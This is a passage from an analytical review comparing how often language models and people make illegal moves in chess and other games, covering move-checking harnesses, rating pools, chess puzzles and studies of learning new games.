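The code can also only check moves, while the language model still chooses them. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write one function that proposes moves and another that decides whether a move is legal. One reason they give is that illegal moves caused 78% of the model's losses in the Kaggle chess competition.

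Lou and colleagues ran Gemini's functions against the real game program, which reported every illegal move. Gemini then corrected its code, and the cycle repeated until no illegal moves remained or time ran out. They did this for 145 text games and removed any hints about the available moves. In ten new test runs per game, each of up to 1,000 steps, every move was legal in all 145 games.

The number of corrections varied widely, even between versions of chess. The standard game took 64 rounds, a blindfold version took 19, and a longer version took 16.

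During play, Gemini proposes a move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, Gemini gets a warning that it was illegal and tries again. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%, across 16 different two-player games.

The perfect score shows that the code didn't let illegal moves through, but not that it allows every legal one. Code that rejected every attempt to castle, for example, could still score 100%. Lou and colleagues revise the checking function when it accepts an illegal move, but they describe no correction for when it rejects a legal one.

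The method also depends on the real game program to report mistakes. Chess and Chinese chess already have reliable rules programs, so a harness could use one of them instead of code written by the model. Such code is more useful when a game program reports illegal moves but the rules aren't available in advance.

### Rules that rarely matter in testing

Code can pass every test and still lack a rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) added a rule to a small board game that decides some games by the pieces left at the move limit. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. Code without the rule could get a perfect score on a test of random games. A player without the rule won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with it, compared with 49.5% when both had it.

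If a random game triggers a rule with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ random games all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the harm from not knowing the rule to estimate the danger of relying on tests with random games. Lehrach and colleagues used five random games. If $p = 2.5\%$, five games would all miss the rule 88% of the time, and a hundred would still all miss it 8% of the time.

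This matters most when the written rules are incomplete. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, OpenAI's models correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing rule from examples, even when the examples showed it being applied. Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini the full rules, which probably explains why five games were enough.

The rule missing in this experiment concerned how the game ends, but a rule about legal moves could also be missing. In Chinese chess, the ban on checking the enemy King forever is a likely candidate, since random play would seldom produce a run of checks long enough to test it.

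## How far behind human players are the models?

Nobody seems to have compared how often models and people make illegal moves, because the main studies of illegal moves didn't test people on the same positions. The best models of late 2026 appear to play chess about as well as a strong club player, though that estimate comes from games against programs. On one benchmark, the newest models have nearly caught up with people at learning a new game through practice.

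### The missing human baseline

Chen and colleagues assume in their Chinese chess study that people who know the rules make legal moves nearly 100% of the time. Pleiss and colleagues write that people can consistently find legal moves in any chess position, however strange. Neither group tested people, but Pleiss and colleagues suggest a human study on their boards as future work.

For experienced players in ordinary games, the assumption must be close to the truth. "Nearly 100%" was also precise enough when DeepSeek-R1 failed on 40% of its attempts. It is too vague for the models of late 2026, which give a legal chess move on about 98% to 99.8% of first attempts in ordinary games:

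| Share of moves that are legal | One illegal move in about |
|---|---|
| 98% | 1 game of 40 moves |
| 99% | 2.5 games |
| 99.8% | 12.5 games |
| 99.99% | 250 games |

If people's true rate of legal moves were 99.5%, the best models would already break the rules less often than people. If it were 99.99%, a model at 99.8% would break them 20 times as often as people.

A small study could measure the human rate. If players make $N$ moves without an illegal one, and errors are independent, their illegal-move rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. About 3,000 moves, or 75 games, without an illegal one would therefore show that the rate is under one in a thousand.

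Existing game records are little help in measuring how often people try illegal moves, because online chess sites don't let players enter them. There seem to be no published counts for beginners' games, fast chess or blindfold play, where people probably make the most illegal moves.

### Illegal moves under tournament rules

Tournament penalties aren't a good substitute for such counts. Under FIDE rules, a player completes an illegal move only by pressing the clock. A player who notices the mistake before then can make a different move without a penalty, but must normally use the piece they already touched.

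A reasoning model can similarly produce an illegal move in its reasoning and correct it before answering, whereas a direct-answer model has no chance to revise its move.

FIDE also penalises a player who presses the clock without moving, or who castles with both hands, as if they had made an illegal move. But in fast games without close supervision, an illegal move stands if the opponent replies before anyone objects. A count of penalties would therefore include some legal moves and leave out some illegal ones.

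FIDE's rules show that people sometimes miss checks. One rule for fast games covers positions where both kings are in check, which can't happen if both players follow the rules. The arbiter waits for one more move and declares a draw if the position is still illegal.

Before the penalties changed in 2014, a third illegal move lost a standard game and a single one lost a blitz game, according to an article in ChessBase's *CHESS Magazine*. The writer, who was involved in many amateur tournaments, remembers illegal moves as a "non-issue" there, though this is an impression rather than a count. The writer adds that nobody really noticed when officials handled one incorrectly.

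Today a first illegal move only gives the opponent two extra minutes, or one in rapid and blitz. Pleiss and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that an illegal move immediately loses the game under the rules, which is their reason for scoring it like a checkmate.

### Chess players and unfamiliar symbols

Pleiss and colleagues support their view of human players with one experiment from Reingold and Sheridan's *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (2023). The experiment tested how quickly people recognise a double check, in which two pieces attack the king at once.

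The players saw six 4×4 boards, each with a king in one corner and two possible attackers. Only one board contained a double check, and they had to find it as quickly and accurately as possible. The pieces were visible only on the board the player was looking at. In half the trials they appeared as the usual chess symbols, and in the other half as letters, such as B for bishop.

Reingold and Sheridan recruited 18 experts, with an average rating of 2231, and 24 novices. The novices were club players who knew the rules but had never entered a rated tournament.

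| Players | Errors with symbols | Errors with letters | Time with symbols | Time with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Novices | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

The letters slowed both groups without measurably increasing their errors. They slowed the experts more than the novices, which suggests that part of an expert's speed depends on the familiar look of the pieces.

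Even novices could recognise attacks on a king almost perfectly when the pieces looked strange. This is relevant because language models make many of their illegal moves when they are in check. But the players in the experiment did not choose moves, and each board had three pieces, compared with up to 22 on Pleiss and colleagues' random boards. The players had also completed 96 practice trials.

The experiment changed how the pieces looked but not how familiar the positions were. The letters also stood on the squares of a drawn board, so the players could see where each piece was, whereas a model reading a FEN string has to work it out.

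These error rates also don't estimate how often people make illegal moves in games. If a player broke the rules on 0.7% of moves, they would make an illegal move in about a quarter of 40-move games. People searching six boards in a hurry may well make more mistakes than people playing a game.

Older research gives some reason to expect that random boards would affect people too. Reingold and Sheridan describe experiments from 1973 in which William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a position and asked them to reproduce it. Experts did far better than novices with positions from real games, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. Later work found that experts do have a small advantage on random boards. Experts also take in a larger part of the board at a glance than novices, but only in realistic positions.

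Skilled players therefore lose much of their perceptual advantage on a random board. Under time pressure, they might miss a distant attacker more often. But with the board in front of them and enough time, they don't need to remember the position, and even novices manage to follow the rules without knowing the patterns an expert knows. A small increase in illegal moves seems plausible, but one as large as Gemini 3 Flash's, from 0.2% to 51.6%, would be very surprising.

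### Looking at a board and reading a line of text

Most comparisons pair a person looking at a board with a model reading text. This position shows how different the two tasks are:

`4k3/3n4/8/1B6/8/8/8/4K3 b`

It is Black's turn. Black has a king on e8 and a knight on d7, and White has a bishop on b5 and a king on e1. The knight blocks the bishop's attack on the black king, so all six of the knight's moves are illegal and Black must move the king.

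On a board, a player can see that the bishop, knight and king stand on one diagonal. Someone reading the text has to count along three ranks to locate the pieces, work out that b5, c6, d7 and e8 form a diagonal, and check that c6 is empty, which depends on the "8" elsewhere in the string. Most people would probably draw the board or set it up before choosing a move.

Showing the model a picture would also make the comparison unfair, because pictures favour people. In the tabletop test by Peper and colleagues, hobbyists were much better than models at simple questions about what was in a picture. FEN probably favours models, which have read many more FEN strings than most players have.

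A model that receives only the list of moves is playing the equivalent of blindfold chess. Players at a board can see the current position, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well they would track forty moves in their heads. DeepSeek-R1's 44.6% legality in ChessArena's blindfold mode therefore shouldn't be compared with the near-perfect legality that people are assumed to have at a board.

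A fair test would match the conditions for both sides:

| Condition | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Positions | The same boards, with the same share of checks |
| Presentation | The same text, picture or move list |
| Working space | Paper for the person if the model may write out its reasoning |
| Knowledge of the game | The same written rules and explanation of the notation |
| Help | The same list of legal moves, if any, and the same retries and feedback |
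| Answers | The same format, with unreadable answers counted separately |

Time is harder to match, because there is no obvious way to convert a person's seconds into a model's tokens. Researchers could test people at several time limits and models at several token limits. They could compare direct-answer models with people who have a few seconds per move, and reasoning models with people who have several minutes.

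The size of the gap also depends on which people are tested. Someone who learned chess last week and someone who has played for twenty years both know the rules, but they surely don't break them equally often. Testing both groups on known and random boards would show whether people's errors also increase with unfamiliarity, and Pleiss and colleagues' argument needs that comparison.

### Chess puzzles

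Researchers have compared people and models more directly on playing strength. Epoch AI gave five people a sample of its Chess Puzzles, in which the solver must find the single best move in a position.

To generate the puzzles, a program played six random moves for each side and then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish searched the finished game for positions with one clearly best move that the weaker version had missed. The program discarded positions where the best move captured an undefended piece or used a less valuable piece to capture a more valuable one.

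Each player received 20 randomly chosen puzzles and worked alone, without an engine or AI:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Player D's score is out of 19 because Epoch AI accidentally showed this player the solution to one puzzle. Together, the five players solved 57 of 99 puzzles, or 58%. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best of the leading models scored below 40% on the full set of 100.

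The sample given to the human players was also harder than the full set. As of October 2026, models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on it. If the sample was harder for people by the same amount, the five players would have solved about 63% of the full set and led the best model of December 2025 by more than 23 points.

With so few puzzles, the individual scores are imprecise. Player E's 40% is compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 64%, and player A's 75% is compatible with a rate from 51% to 91%. This imprecision may be why player B scored higher than player C despite being rated 230 points lower.

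The December 2025 result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark and reran every model it could. Models tested on both versions scored about the same, but newer models play much better. On the chess leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is rated 1072 at high effort. GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, is rated 1996.

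### Why ratings from different pools don't match

Chess ratings seem to offer an easy way to compare models with people, but an Elo rating has meaning only within its own pool of players. The system predicts that player A, rated $R_A$, will score an average of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against player B, rated $R_B$, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76.

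The formula uses only the difference between the two players' ratings, so a site could add 500 points to every player's rating without changing its predictions. The general level of ratings in a pool is therefore arbitrary unless players who compete in several pools link it to others.

Comparing a model's rating directly with a person's can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 in Kaggle's Game Arena but is rated 1963 at high effort on the leaderboard. Against a person rated 1600, the formula would predict a score of 17% from the lower rating and 89% from the higher one. Neither prediction would be sound unless the person's rating came from the same pool as the model's.

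Part of the difference comes from reasoning effort, since the same model is rated only 623 on the leaderboard at medium effort. Similarly, o3 is rated 1334 there, while Kolasani and colleagues estimated its rating at low effort to be 758 on Chess.com's scale.

The leaderboard tries to connect its ratings to human ones. It includes programs with fixed ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess, such as Maia-1100, which imitates amateur players. It then uses survey data to convert the higher ratings to FIDE's scale:

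| Model and effort | Games | Lichess rating | 95% range | FIDE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 60 | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 1825 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 11 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 1652 |

A player needs a FIDE rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster. If Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated rating is right, the model would score about 11% against an opponent at that level, but it would beat most club players.

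The FIDE estimates are less certain than the ranges in the table suggest, because those ranges cover only the uncertainty in the Lichess ratings. The survey adds more error, and the difference between the Lichess and FIDE scales isn't constant. It is 111 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 233 for GPT-6 Astra. Results against programs may also not predict results against people, who could learn to exploit a model's weaknesses.

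A model also loses a leaderboard game if it makes a second illegal move, while Lichess doesn't accept illegal moves from people. If errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra, with a legal-move rate of 99.5%, would lose about 2% of 40-move games this way, and Claude Fable 5.2, with a rate of 98.2%, would lose about 16%. Fable might therefore have a noticeably higher rating if the leaderboard handled illegal moves as Lichess does.

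### Learning a new game

A few years ago, people easily beat language models even at simple games. In *LLMARENA*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) played Connect Four against seven models, including GPT-4, and won all 35 games. They noticed that even GPT-4 sometimes missed a winning move.

GPT-5 did much better in an informal tournament held after its release in August 2025. The organiser recruited friends and family to play against four OpenAI models and a program that moved at random. They played three familiar games and three that the organiser had invented, so that neither side could rely on remembered strategy. Each side met every other side once in each game, for a total of 90 games. The table shows points out of five:

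| Game | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Go, on a 9×9 board | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Connect Four | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fantastical Chess (invented) | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shove (invented) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hugs and Kisses (invented) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 23.5 | 27 | 14 | 12 | 5.5 | 8 |

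GPT-5 scored 14 points out of 15 at the invented games, where the organiser had expected the models to do worse, and 13 at the familiar ones. The people scored 9.5 and 14. They did best at the more complex games and lost most of their points at Hugs and Kisses, one of the two simplest.

The sample is far too small to settle much. People and GPT-5 played each other only six times. The people won at chess and Go, while GPT-5 won at Connect Four, Shove and Hugs and Kisses. Excluding Hugs and Kisses, the people scored 8.5 out of 10 at the invented games and GPT-5 scored 9.

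The human players were also mostly beginners. Most had never played chess before, and the organiser guessed that all of them would be rated below 1000. Yet their chess rating on the tournament's own Elo-like scale was 2823, close to the FIDE ratings of the world's best players. They had won all their games in a tiny pool, and the organiser's formula makes rating differences about 2.3 times their usual size.

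The tournament was a weak test of whether models make legal moves, because a model forfeited only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row. Nobody had a chance to practise, although the organiser saw people work out better strategies during their first game.

Yingying Guo and colleagues studied practice more systematically in an August 2026 preprint, which Fukai (2026) summarises in Japanese in *Guo ら*. They had 32 students play 709 games of three kinds, and applied the same measures to four types of AI agent designed to improve themselves. With practice, the students mostly moved away from choosing the largest immediate gain and began to look further ahead. On measures specific to each kind of game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved.

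The agents' improvements were often short-lived. Guo and colleagues found that the agents reflected on their games but couldn't turn those reflections into changes in behaviour they could reuse.

The newest models do better on EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, which each model plays ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. The title's comparison with humans is about how much the models improved, not how well they played. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

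None of these tests counts illegal moves. A newly invented game would be a good place to compare how often people and models make them, because both could start from the same written rules and neither would have years of practice. Lehrach and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a new chess variant, but its opponent was a program, not a person who had just read the rules.
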